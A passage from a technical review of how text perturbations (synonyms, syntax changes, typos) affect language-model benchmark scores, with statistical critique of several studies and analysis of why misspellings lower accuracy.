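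Readers can't do this calculation if a paper publishes only the two accuracies. A drop of 2.5 points on 1,000 items could come from 60 losses and 35 gains, or from 260 losses and 235 gains. The second split could easily arise by chance (p is about 0.26).

Small drops on small test sets are close to meaningless. In *DecodingTrust*, common noise lowered GPT-4's score by 0.57 points, or five sentences out of 872. The most favourable case for a real effect is that only those five answers changed, all from right to wrong. Even then, the exact version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of $2 \times (1/2)^5$, or 0.0625, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. If other answers also changed in both directions, the evidence is weaker still.

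Some answers would have changed without any edit, because many models choose their words partly at random, and hosted models can vary slightly even when the tester turns that randomness off. The tester can measure this by running the unchanged items twice with the same settings and counting the changes. If, in the example, 20 questions go from right to wrong on the second run and 19 go from wrong to right, then the result changes on 3.9% of the questions without any edit, which is the baseline for the 9.5%.

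This noise adds about equally to losses and gains, so it inflates the flip rate but barely changes the accuracy drop. But if the tester keeps only the items that the model answered correctly the first time, noise can only lower the score, and those 20 questions would look like errors caused by the edit.

*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* measured this noise by having the open model Qwen 2.5 72B grade each unedited student answer ten times. All ten runs agreed on 85.6% of the answers when the grade was either correct or incorrect, but on only 54% when there were five possible grades. A tester who runs the items twice should see less variation, because two runs have fewer chances to disagree than ten, but probably still too much to ignore.

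### Comparing rankings

People often use benchmarks to choose between models, so it also matters whether an edit changes their order. Kendall's rank correlation, written $\tau$, looks at every pair of models. If $C$ pairs keep the same order on the edited test and $D$ pairs reverse, then, leaving ties aside,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

$\tau$ is 1 if the order of the models stays the same and −1 if it reverses completely. Twenty-three models form 253 pairs, so a $\tau$ of 0.98 means two or three pairs swapped.

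Kendall's $\tau$ doesn't measure the size of the drop. Every model could lose 30 points and $\tau$ would still be 1. In Lunardi and colleagues' experiment, $\tau$ stayed above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, although most models did worse on the paraphrases. On MMLU, a set of four-option questions on 57 subjects, 28 of the 34 models did worse.

A low $\tau$ can also mislead, because models with nearly equal scores can swap places by chance. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) tested 41 open models on sorting 500 voice assistant requests into 60 types, such as setting an alarm. The top five scored between 68.6% and 71.8%, and McNemar's test found no significant difference between any two of them. If an edit reshuffled those five, we would learn little about the edit.

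### Synonyms, syntax and 23 models

Kostić and colleagues used the accuracy drop, McNemar's test and Kendall's $\tau$ in one of the more thorough experiments of this kind. They tested 23 models, the smallest with 270 million parameters and the largest with 235 billion, on three benchmarks:

- MMLU, for which they used 15,858 questions.
- SQuAD, the reading test, for which they used 1,000 questions.
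- AMEGA, a medical test with 20 patient cases and 135 open questions. A language model scores each response against a list of criteria, with a maximum of 50 points per case.

Llama 3.3 70B wrote both kinds of edit. For the synonym version, it replaced words throughout each item, including the answer options on MMLU. For the syntax version, it made one rearrangement, chosen at random from those the parser had found possible. The models answered without worked examples, and the researchers turned off random word choice.

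The average results were:

| Benchmark and measure | Drop, synonyms | Drop, syntax | $\tau$, synonyms | $\tau$, syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, accuracy in points | 7.72 | 1.64 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD, word overlap with the stored answer (F1), in points | 3.38 | 2.72 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA, score out of 50 | 1.25 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

On MMLU, replacing words with synonyms caused a significant drop in accuracy for 22 of the 23 models. The exception was Gemma 3 270M, which scored 13.3% on the original questions, well below chance, and so had no above-chance accuracy to lose. Llama 3.3 70B lost 9.3 points on synonyms it had chosen itself, about as much as other models of similar accuracy.

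In the published scores, the synonym edit caused only two swaps in the MMLU ranking, with GPT-4.1 mini overtaking GPT-OSS-20b and Gemma 3 4B overtaking Llama 3.2 3B. The SQuAD ranking changed more, and GPT-4.1 Nano fell from 8th place to 12th. Kostić and colleagues conclude that leaderboards for complex tasks are brittle, but that may be too strong for SQuAD. They also scored the answers by similarity of meaning, and on that measure eight of the 23 models were within one point of each other before any edit, so a small change could easily reorder them.

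Kostić and colleagues' most surprising result is that larger models lost more accuracy to synonyms on MMLU but less on SQuAD and AMEGA. The correlation between the logarithm of a model's size and its drop in accuracy was 0.84 on MMLU, −0.47 on SQuAD and −0.67 on AMEGA. They think the results, taken as a whole, suggest that models rely more on surface word patterns than on an abstract grasp of language, and that a top-scoring model might just be the best at overfitting to a benchmark's wording.

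### What if the edit broke the question?

This reading assumes that the edited questions still have the same answers and still test the same knowledge. The MMLU question about Abraham Maslow gives some reason for doubt. It asks which approach expresses his idea that some motives matter more to survival than others. The options change like this:

| Original option | After synonym substitution |
|---|---|
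| Homeostatic regulation | Equilibrium regulation |
| Goal-setting | Objective-establishing |
| Expectancy-value | Anticipation-benefit |
| Hierarchy of needs (correct) | Ladder of necessities (correct) |

The question tests whether the reader knows that Maslow's theory is called the "Hierarchy of needs", but the edited version no longer contains that name. A psychologist could probably still pick "Ladder of necessities", since a ladder suggests an order, but would be decoding a disguised phrase instead of recalling a term. The same kind of edit could easily leave other questions in the benchmark with no recognisable answer. Kostić and colleagues report no human check of the rewritten items, so nobody knows how often this happened.

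Broken questions could by themselves make better models lose more. Kostić and colleagues did not make the calculation that follows, which uses only their published scores. Suppose that the edit makes a share $v$ of four-option questions unanswerable, that models guess on those, and that nothing else changes. A model with original accuracy $a$ then scores $(1-v)a + 0.25v$ on the edited test, so its drop is

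$$a - \big[(1-v)a + 0.25v\big] = v(a - 0.25)$$

A model that was already guessing loses no accuracy, and the drop grows with original accuracy. Larger models usually score higher on MMLU, so they would lose more even if they relied on surface wording no more than small models do. The table compares the reported drops with the formula's values for $v = 0.16$, or about one broken question in six.

| Model | Original accuracy | Reported drop | Drop if $v = 0.16$ | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
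|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 86.1 | 9.7 | 9.8 | 15.9% |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.5 | 9.4 | 9.7 | 15.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.9 | 8.8 | 9.6 | 14.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4 | 9.3 | 8.9 | 16.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 | 18.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 69.6 | 10.2 | 7.1 | 22.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0 | 9.7 | 6.6 | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.0 | 7.0 | 5.3 | 21.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 19.6% |

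The formula fits well for the models at the top and roughly for those at the bottom, but it underestimates the drops for GPT-5 Nano and Qwen3 4B by about three points each. Across all 23 models, it gives an average drop of 6.8 points, compared with the reported 7.7. Raising $v$ to 0.18 makes the average about right, but then the formula gives GPT-OSS-120b a drop of 11.0 points, when it lost 9.7.

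The percentage in the last column is lower for the strongest models than for those in the middle. If broken questions explained everything, it would be the same for every model. Under the same assumptions, $v$ can be no larger than the lowest figure, Gemini's 14.7%, which would account for about 6.2 of the 7.7 points. Something else must explain the rest, and it lowers mid-sized scores most. Weaker models may be worse at handling unusual synonyms, or strong models may still be able to decode many of the damaged questions. Neither possibility supports the claim that larger models are more fragile.

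(The correlation between original accuracy and the synonym drop is 0.94 across the 23 models, but the three weakest models do much of the work. It is 0.66 among the other 20, whose drops rise with accuracy only about half as fast as the formula says they should.)

A broken share of around 15% seems plausible, since the human checkers for *FLUKE* rejected 10–30% of edited items for most kinds of edit, though some of those were only unnatural. A smaller share could produce the same drop if the edits sometimes made a different option look correct, because models would then do worse than guessing on those items. The syntax edits kept the words and would need a $v$ of only about 4% to produce their 1.64-point drop. This is consistent with broken items causing the drops, but equally consistent with Kostić and colleagues' explanation.

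The other two benchmarks give mixed evidence for the broken-question account. On SQuAD, the editing model had instructions to leave the answer string unchanged, so fewer items should have broken, and larger models did lose less. Larger models also lost less on AMEGA, where the answers had no such protection, which is harder to reconcile with that account.

In *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations*, Cohen Inger, Elisha and colleagues (2025) also found that higher-scoring and larger models tend to be more sensitive to rewording. They rephrased MMLU questions for 32 models and report an average drop of 2.75%. They suggest that stronger models depend more on the benchmark's phrasing. That might be true, but questions broken by the rephrasing would produce the same pattern. Lunardi and colleagues reworded only the question, not the answer options. Among their larger models, the more accurate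 ones gave more consistent answers (a correlation of 0.79), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that stronger models depend more on exact wording.

Memorised questions could also contribute to a drop in scores. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that MMLU scores fell by an average of 7.0 points after surface changes, and fell most in the subjects it rates as most contaminated.

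### Checking the edited items

Checking individual items can reveal scoring errors, as an example from *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* shows. A student had to say what happens when someone closes a switch in a circuit, and the reference answer was "The motor will run." The student wrote "The motor will go on", which the grading model accepted. The synonym program changed this to "The alarm will go off", which the model rejected. The model was right, but its verdict counted as an error because the answer was still labeled correct.

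In another case, both the program and the model were at fault. The program garbled an answer about the hardness of topaz into phrases such as "none others them same materials". The model's stated reason for marking it wrong was that the student had named quartz, but that word doesn't appear in the edited answer. Without an audit of the full set, it is impossible to tell how much of the harm from synonym swaps is due to the program and how much to the model.

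The most direct check is to have people answer both versions. For each question, half of the group gets the original and the other half gets the edited version, so nobody sees both. MMLU would need people who know each subject. If these experts score 90% on the originals and the edit made 16% of questions unanswerable, they should lose about 10 points. Around 200 answers to each version would probably reveal a drop of that size. If the experts lose almost nothing and the models lose eight points, the models have a problem with wording. People may also find the new wording a little harder, and their drop is then the baseline for judging the models.

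A blind audit takes less work. Reviewers who don't know the stored answers or the models' results read a random sample of edited items, choose the best answer to each, and mark any item with no clear answer. The sample should include some unedited items, because reviewers will object to a few of those too. If they find 32 bad items among 200 edited ones, the share of broken items is probably between 11% and 21%. If they find four, it is probably below about 5%, and broken items could explain only a small part of the drop on MMLU.

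Li and colleagues did this on a small scale, with ten questions per subject. Eight people rated whether each altered question kept the original's information, reasoning and answer, and whether it was clear. The scale went up to 5, with 4 as the borderline. Li and colleagues' own paraphrases mostly passed in psychology and medicine, but in college mathematics every group of raters gave an average below 4.

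Three language models also did the rating, and their scores are a reason not to leave the audit to a model. The human groups gave medical questions altered by PromptAttack, an older automatic editing method, average scores between 1.6 and 3.6, while the three models gave them between 4.1 and 4.3, which would count as a pass.

Another check by Li and colleagues takes questions that all the models can answer and tests whether a strong model still gets them right after the edit. Paraphrasing lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score by less than one point on average. Putting the options before the question lowered its world history score by 11.5 points, even though this changed no words. The check therefore can't show whether a drop comes from a broken question or from the model's sensitivity to layout. Li and colleagues also found that the Levenshtein distance between the two versions did not track a language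 model's ratings of whether the meaning had survived.

Lunardi and colleagues relied on two indirect signs that their paraphrases were sound, and say that manual checks are still to come. First, models gave more distinct answers as the number of paraphrases grew. This was almost inevitable, since adding a paraphrase, however bad, can never reduce the number of distinct answers. Second, the first and last paraphrases gave the same average accuracy, 54%, but the accuracies would also match if both paraphrases had broken the same share of questions.

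A further check requires the models' individual answers but no human participants. Many models should get a broken question wrong, with their wrong answers scattered over the options, whereas weaknesses in individual models should lead to errors on different questions. Kostić and colleagues have released their edited benchmarks, so others could try this. The evidence would only be suggestive, because models trained on similar text may also share weaknesses.

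After an audit, the tester should report the results both with and without the doubtful items. In the invented example, suppose reviewers read all 1,000 edited questions and find 40 that nobody can answer. The model got 32 of these right before the edit. After it, the model guesses 8 of those 32 correctly and loses the other 24, and it gains 2 of the 8 it had wrong. Removing the 40 questions leaves 36 losses and 33 gains among the other 960. The drop shrinks from 2.5 points to 0.3, so the broken questions, only 4% of the set, caused nearly all of it. The remaining difference is no longer statistically significant under McNemar's test (p is about 0.7).

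The reviewers have to judge the items without seeing which ones the model got wrong. If they check only the 60 new errors, they will miss any broken questions among the items the model newly got right. Removing broken questions only from the errors will make the model look more robust than it is.

### Which models an edit hurts

A model's score on clean text poorly predicts how it will handle edited text. Ganesh and colleagues added four kinds of noise to their 500 voice-assistant requests and looked at the 28 models that had scored above 30% on the clean versions. Lowercasing the text made no difference to any model, and removing punctuation made almost none. Swapping neighbouring words lowered scores slightly. Typos lowered them the most, by amounts that varied widely from model to model.

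Their figures for typos need a correction. The paper gives them in percentage points, but one request out of 500 is worth 0.2 points, so a drop of 1.3 points is impossible. The published numbers do match relative drops:

| Model | Correct without typos | Published drop | Requests lost that would match | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 312 | 1.3 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 359 | 11.7 | 42 | 8.4 |
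| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 259 | 25.9 | 67 | 13.4 |

The main conclusion holds on either measure. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the best score of any model on clean requests but lost about ten times as many requests as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did. However, Ganesh and colleagues base the conclusion on comparisons between individual models, using one random set of typos. The model with the smallest loss out of 28 probably had some luck and would likely lose more on a second set.

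The 20-token limit on every model's answers may also explain the DeepSeek result. A smaller DeepSeek model scored zero because its written reasoning used up all 20 tokens, and typos might make the larger one reason for longer and run out of tokens more often. The paper doesn't report how many of each model's answers were unreadable. Counting those separately from wrong answers would show whether the typos led the model to wrong answers or just to longer reasoning.

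So far the edits have been the same for every model. A tester who picks edits after seeing the models' answers can change a comparison far more. Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, found that such edits can change how models rank on MMLU. *Selective Perturbations as a Diagnostic for Benchmark-Based LLM Comparisons* (2026) describes a search for small edits that change one target model's answer but not those of a set of reference models. The targets were Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. Their accuracy fell by 38 to 44 points, while the reference models lost at most 4 and models not used in the search lost at most 10.

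These results also help show whether an edit broke a question. An edit that destroys a question should hurt every model, so if one model fails but the others still answer correctly, the answer is probably still recoverable. This isn't certain, since a model might remember the original question and answer that instead. The researchers read through the edits and found that those affecting Qwen3.5 9B more often damaged a key term of the subject, much as the Maslow edit did, while those affecting Gemma 3 12B were more often mild changes, such as a near-synonym, a shift in formality or different capitalization.

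The same search can also find edits that raise one model's score. A developer could use it to make a rival look fragile or its own model look robust, and each edited question might seem reasonable on its own. The high values of $\tau$ in the other experiments don't rule this out, because nobody chose those edits with a particular model in mind. Readers of a robustness comparison therefore need to know whether the testers chose their edits before or after seeing the models' answers.

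## Why misspellings lower accuracy

One wrong letter can change several of the tokens that a language model receives. The model has to recover the intended word from unfamiliar pieces, and it sometimes fails. A misspelling can also remove information that the rest of the text doesn't supply, especially when it changes a number. Experiments have only partly separated how these two effects lower accuracy.

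### From one letter to several tokens

Most current tokenisers use byte-pair encoding. To build one, a developer starts from single bytes (in English, single characters) and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a body of text into a new token. Common words become single tokens, while rare strings stay split into several. The tokeniser applies these merges in a fixed order, so it always splits the same word the same way.

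*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) uses the definition "a young swan" as an example. The word "young" is one token, but a stray "e" turns it into "youneg", which the tokeniser splits into "you" and "neg". The model has a learned vector for each token, so it starts from the vectors for "you" and "neg" instead of the one for "young".

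In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) measured how much errors in a text change its tokens, using five families of tokeniser. At a 10% error rate, changing one letter altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, depending on the tokeniser. Deleting a whole word altered only 1.0 to 1.7.

The model's layers, which process the text one after another, then have to put the word back together. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) describes two steps. First, attention, the mechanism that combines information from different tokens, gathers the pieces of the word at its last token. Then the feedforward parts of the layers, which work on one token at a time, add a representation of the whole word. To measure how often this succeeds, Kaplan and colleagues split words that are normally one token in Llama 2 7B and checked whether the model's internal representation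 at the last piece was closest to the vector for the original word. This was true in at least one layer for 93.2% of words when they only moved the token boundaries, as in "ca" and "ts" for "cats", and for 66% when they introduced a typo.

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use the words they rebuild in this way. They fed three models text as single characters and subtracted the recovered word from the internal representation. Accuracy fell substantially when they did this from the early layers onwards, but hardly changed when they began in the late layers, so the models evidently need the recovered word early on. Even without any subtraction, single-character text lowered Gemma 2 9B's accuracy by 4 to 8 percentage points on four benchmarks, and Llama 3.2 3B's by 31 to 36.

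### What scrambled letters still reveal

Misspelled words can often be recovered because English spelling contains more information than a reader needs. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) asked why language models can often read words with scrambled inner letters, even though "form" and "from" then look the same. In the British National Corpus, a large collection of texts, only 0.12% of distinct words become indistinguishable from another word in this way. The share is 1.27% if the first and last letters can move too. But many of these words are common. The published frequencies imply that they make up about 2.5% of the corpus's roughly 100 million words when only the inner letters move, and over a third when all the letters can move. The small number of distinct words affected therefore can't alone explain why scrambled text stays readable.

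Context often reveals which word a misspelling stands for. Sperduti and Moreo blanked out the ambiguous word in millions of sentences and had BERT choose between the candidates. It preferred the right one about 97% of the time. The rest of each sentence was spelt correctly, so the test shows how much the context reveals, not how well BERT reads scrambled text. Models may not use all of that information. *Word Form Matters* (2025) reports that three Llama models recovered scrambled words mainly from the letters, with context adding little.

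Typos in numbers are harder to correct than typos in words. If two letters in "film" are swapped, only one word is plausible, but swapping the digits in 48 gives 84, which is also a valid number.

### Typos on four benchmarks

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, ran the most detailed recent test. They used four benchmarks:

- BoolQ, yes-or-no questions about a passage
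- PIQA, a choice between two ways of doing an everyday physical task
- HellaSwag, a choice between four continuations of a text
- GSM8K, school maths problems with a free answer

They edited 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the words in three ways: replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key, swapping two adjacent letters, or adding filler such as "um" and "you know". Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 1,000 items per benchmark, and the researchers repeated everything with three seeds. These are the percentages correct, averaged here over the four models:

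| Edit | Severity | BoolQ | PIQA | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.9 | 79.7 | 61.6 | 68.6 |
| Keyboard errors | 5% | 80.9 | 70.8 | 51.3 | 61.9 |
| | 10% | 76.7 | 63.3 | 48.0 | 55.7 |
| | 20% | 67.1 | 53.3 | 37.8 | 38.2 |
| | 30% | 56.4 | 48.9 | 29.5 | 19.1 |
| Letter swaps | 5% | 82.5 | 70.6 | 52.5 | 54.9 |
| | 10% | 78.7 | 63.4 | 46.7 | 44.4 |
| | 20% | 68.9 | 54.4 | 36.0 | 23.3 |
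| | 30% | 62.1 | 50.4 | 29.7 | 11.2 |
| Filler words | 30% | 85.6 | 79.4 | 61.2 | 69.1 |

Filler words changed the average by less than a point on every benchmark at every severity. At 10% keyboard errors, the models lost 55% of their above-chance accuracy on PIQA, 37% on HellaSwag, 26% on BoolQ and 19% on GSM8K. Zhu and colleagues conclude that typos do the most harm to multi-step reasoning, since GSM8K falls furthest, but GSM8K also has the most room to fall, because guessing scores about 50% on BoolQ and PIQA, 25% on HellaSwag and almost nothing on GSM8K. Letter swaps lowered GSM8K accuracy by nearly twice as many points as keyboard errors did (24 against 13), while the two kinds of typo did similar damage on the other three benchmarks.

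Zhu and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, the latter with its extended reasoning turned off and then set to high. They edited 10% of the words. The averages over the four benchmarks were:

| Model | No edits | Keyboard errors | Letter swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning high | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |

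The claim that extended reasoning amplifies the damage from misspellings has weaker support than it seems to, because each benchmark supplied only 100 items. With keyboard errors, GPT-5.4 answered 326 of the 400 questions correctly without extended reasoning and 303 with it. HellaSwag accounts for 14 of those 23 lost questions, and on PIQA extended reasoning did better. If the two runs are treated as separate samples, the 95% interval for the drop in accuracy is about 0 to 11 percentage points. Extended reasoning fairly clearly didn't solve the problem, but a larger test is needed to determine whether it lowers accuracy further.

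Larger models may cope better with misspellings. Llama 3.3 70B lost only one point to keyboard errors on each of BoolQ and GSM8K, again with 100 questions each. Tsuji and colleagues added one stray character to definitions that each model had understood without it. The 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 then identified 86% of the defined words, the 9-billion version 93% and the 27-billion version 95%. Other studies found no such pattern. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) reports losses of up to 10 points from Korean typos, and one model with 7.8 billion parameters lost more than its 2.4-billion sibling to one kind of error. *LANTERN* (2026) also found that larger models weren't reliably more robust. In its tests, typos steadily lowered scores on MMLU but had no clear effect on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.

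As of December 2026, there appear to be no published typo tests of any model newer than GPT-5.4. Nobody outside the developers seems to know whether GPT-6 Astra, for instance, still loses nine points.

### Is the splitting to blame?

Zhu and colleagues argue that typos lower accuracy because they break words into rare pieces, a process the researchers call fragmentation. Because typos also make the prompt longer, the researchers ran a control with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 GSM8K problems, editing 10% of the words. In one version, they added enough neutral words to match the token count of the misspelt versions.

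| Version | Tokens | New tokens as a share of the original | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59 | 0% | 69.4% |
| Filler words | 63 | 1.0% | 68.6% |
| Neutral padding | 62 | 1.0% | 66.2% |
| Keyboard errors | 62 | 8.0% | 64.2% |
| Letter swaps | 62 | 7.9% | 68.2% |

The keyboard version scored two points below the padding, a difference of ten problems, which could easily be chance. The letter swaps broke up words just as much, yet scored higher than the padding. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this result doesn't fit. The larger discrepancy is with the main experiment, where the same model, on the same benchmark at the same severity, scored 51.8% with keyboard errors and 42.0% with letter swaps. Letter swaps lowered its score by 28 points in that experiment but by about one point in the control. They don't explain the difference, and the control may have used milder edits.

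Their broader statistical analysis uses logistic regression to relate fragmentation to the odds of a wrong answer after the edit, across 4,160 cases in which a model had answered the clean item correctly. An increase of one standard deviation in fragmentation multiplied those odds by 1.93. When the regression also included the number of added tokens, the figure rose to 2.84, and added tokens no longer predicted more errors. This is good evidence against length as the cause, but it doesn't isolate the effect of splitting words, because items with more typos have more wrong letters and altered numbers as well as more broken words.

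A cleaner test changes the token boundaries and leaves every letter alone. As Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, point out, a typo can alter the boundaries, the wording and the meaning all at once, while re-splitting alters only the boundaries. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, re-split whole prompts at random and ran three models on 20 benchmarks. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its original performance on average, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1%. Llama 3.1 8B also took part in the typo experiment, so its losses in percentage points can go side by side:

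| Benchmark | Whole prompt re-split, letters unchanged | Keyboard errors in 10% of words | Letter swaps in 10% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 19.2 | 11.1 | 8.2 |
| PIQA | 12.6 | 17.2 | 12.8 |
| HellaSwag | 14.2 | 12.0 | 13.9 |
| GSM8K | 11.7 | 18.0 | 27.8 |

The two teams used different prompts and got different clean scores, so small differences between their results mean little. But re-splitting alone can greatly lower the accuracy of a model this size, which supports part of the fragmentation account. Re-splitting affected the whole prompt, while the typos affected only a tenth of the words, so a re-split word that also has a wrong letter must do far more harm than one that is only re-split. On GSM8K, letter swaps in a tenth of the words lowered accuracy more than twice as much as re-splitting the whole prompt.

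Two comparisons with models that don't use ordinary tokenisers suggest that the tokeniser matters, though neither involves a large chatbot. Tao and colleagues gave four small models the same extra training and then corrupted 10% of the characters in their input. The model that reads single characters kept 70% of its score on a sentence-similarity task, while the three with ordinary tokenisers kept 49% to 55%. Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, compared BERT with PIXEL, a model that reads text as an image. With MulTypo errors at a 40% rate, BERT lost 20.4% of its clean accuracy on the SST-2 film reviews and PIXEL lost 3.5%. Tang and colleagues caution that the two models also differ in other ways, including how they were trained.

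### When the typo changes the answer

The odd GSM8K result has a simpler explanation. Zhu and colleagues define their edits as ones that preserve meaning, but their letter-swapping program also swapped digits. In an invented example, a shop sells 48 pens at $2 each and the stored answer is $96. If the program changes 48 to 84, the right answer becomes $168, but a model that gives that answer is marked wrong.

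Zhu and colleagues examined 237 cases at 10% severity where a model had solved the clean problem. When a swap hit a number, 77% of the answers became wrong, compared with 33% when it didn't. Once the regression included whether a number was hit, neither the share of damaged tokens nor how much attention they received helped to predict errors. They conclude that typos do harm when they destroy details that the model can't find elsewhere in the prompt. Changing a number does destroy such a detail, but it is also a flaw in the test, because the edit did not preserve the answer.

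The paper doesn't report how many problems had a changed number. If a problem contains two numbers of at least two digits, and the program edits each word with a probability of 10%, the chance of editing at least one of those numbers is $1 - 0.9^2$, or 19%. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 lost 15 points on GSM8K to letter swaps but only 4 to keyboard errors. Llama 3.3 70B lost 13 points to letter swaps and 1 to keyboard errors. Changed numbers alone could account for letter-swap losses of about this size, so the strongest models may have had little trouble with the misspelt words themselves. The smaller models clearly had trouble with them, since a third of their answers became wrong even when the numbers were intact.

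Two further experiments fit this explanation. Zhu and colleagues imitated scanning errors, such as "rn" for "m", in 20% of the words in GSM8K problems. New tokens came to 15.4% of the original length, yet Llama 3.3 70B still solved 93% of the problems, compared with 95% of clean ones. Letter swaps in 10% of words added only 4.8% but lowered the score to 79%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that scanning errors produce tokens more familiar to the model. Numbers altered by the letter swaps would explain the result equally well if the scanning errors left numbers readable.

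The other experiment used maths problems with an irrelevant sentence added. Across 400 cases from four models, swapping letters in the relevant text lowered accuracy by 21.0 points (95% interval 14.5 to 28.0), while swapping letters in an equally long irrelevant passage lowered it by 2.5 points (−1.2 to 6.2). Misspellings by themselves therefore did little harm. The effect depended on the content of the misspelled text, and the relevant text also contained the important numbers.

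Protecting numbers, as MulTypo does, would have prevented this confusion. With an open model, testers can also split the unedited text into different tokens. Any extra loss from real typos then roughly shows the effect of the wrong letters themselves. Even a careful typo test partly measures the tokeniser. Tao and colleagues compared how nine sentence-embedding models, which turn sentences into vectors, declined as errors increased. The models differed by about 2% under word deletion and by 14% under character errors. Among models that shared a tokeniser, the difference under character errors fell to between 6% and 9%. A model that does badly with typos may therefore have a tokeniser poorly suited to them, and could still cope well with unfamiliar styles or subjects.

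### Restoring what the typo damaged

Zhu and colleagues also tried to find out what goes wrong inside the model. Damaged tokens attract more than their share of attention, which leaves less for the rest of the prompt. The researchers call this attention diversion. They ran each model on a clean and a misspelt version of the same GSM8K problem, then copied parts of the clean run into the misspelt one. They restored the attention pattern, the content (the vectors of the original tokens), or both. For each repair they calculated

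$$\text{recovery} = \frac{A_{\text{repaired}} - A_{\text{misspelt}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{misspelt}}}$$

where $A$ is accuracy. Full repair gives 100%, and a negative value means that the repair made things worse. Each cell rests on 100 problems with letter swaps at 10% severity, and the brackets give 95% intervals.

| Model | Points lost to typos | Attention restored | Content restored | Both restored |
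|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34 | −41% (−88 to −8) | 56% (24 to 88) | 71% (41 to 103) |
| Mistral 7B | 24 | −25% (−87 to 10) | 25% (−8 to 56) | 54% (17 to 94) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22 | −59% (−164 to −3) | −27% (−100 to 15) | 45% (9 to 79) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 14 | −164% (−625 to −64) | 21% (−100 to 83) | −50% (−300 to 18) |

In the first three models, restoring both helped, while restoring attention alone seemed to do harm. Zhu and colleagues infer that the two kinds of damage are coupled, because clean attention directs the model to the right place but the wrong word is still there. In support, they report that restoring both did significantly better than the sum of the separate effects in all four models. Qwen, however, solved seven fewer problems with both restored than with no repair. This result beat the sum only because restoring attention alone had been so harmful.

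Qwen's intervals are so wide because recovery is calculated as a share of the problems lost to typos, and Qwen lost only 14. The method is also imprecise. A perfect transplant of both parts would recreate the clean run and recover 100%, but the misspelt text has more tokens, so the researchers had to copy one clean token onto several fragments. This mismatch may cause some of the harm from restoring attention. Restoring the content also restores any number that a typo changed, so part of the recovery comes from giving the model the original problem again.

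### Why the obvious repairs fell short

Spell-checking the prompt before the model read it appeared to help little, if at all, when Zhu and colleagues tested it with Llama 3.1 8B on 100 questions per condition. On BoolQ, it recovered 3 of the 10 answers lost to keyboard errors but lost one more with letter swaps. On GSM8K, it gained 2 answers and lost 4. Changes this small are indistinguishable from chance. A spell-checker can replace a garbled word with the wrong dictionary word, which hides the error, and it won't correct 84 to 48 because both are valid numbers.

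When the model corrected the misspelled prompts itself, it got 8 more GSM8K answers right with keyboard errors and no more with letter swaps. On BoolQ, its accuracy fell from 73% to 13%. Zhu and colleagues attribute this drop to the model rewriting passages that the questions depended on. But guessing would get about half of yes-or-no questions right, so many of the answers were probably no longer a usable "yes" or "no". Using Llama 3.3 70B to correct the prompts instead recovered all the accuracy lost on BoolQ with keyboard errors, but none in the other three conditions.

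In other tests too, a model that answers in the wrong format can appear not to understand the question. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied irregular spaces instead of typos. The spaces reduced Gemma 3 1B's MMLU score to zero. Using a clearer prompt and restricting the model's output to valid answer tokens together raised the score to 39%.

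Step-by-step prompting raised GPT-4o's score on 100 clean GSM8K problems from 42% to 90%, and on the letter-swapped versions from 40% to 70%. Zhu and colleagues don't count this prompting as a repair because the accuracy drop from swapping letters grew from 2 points to 20. A user who makes typos would still much prefer the model with step-by-step prompting. Some of the remaining errors may come from changed numbers.

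In their last attempt, Zhu and colleagues flagged suspicious words and replaced them with similar dictionary words. This restored the right word 67–70% of the time but produced no significant gain in any of eight tests. They conclude that robustness has to come from training or from a different way of representing text.

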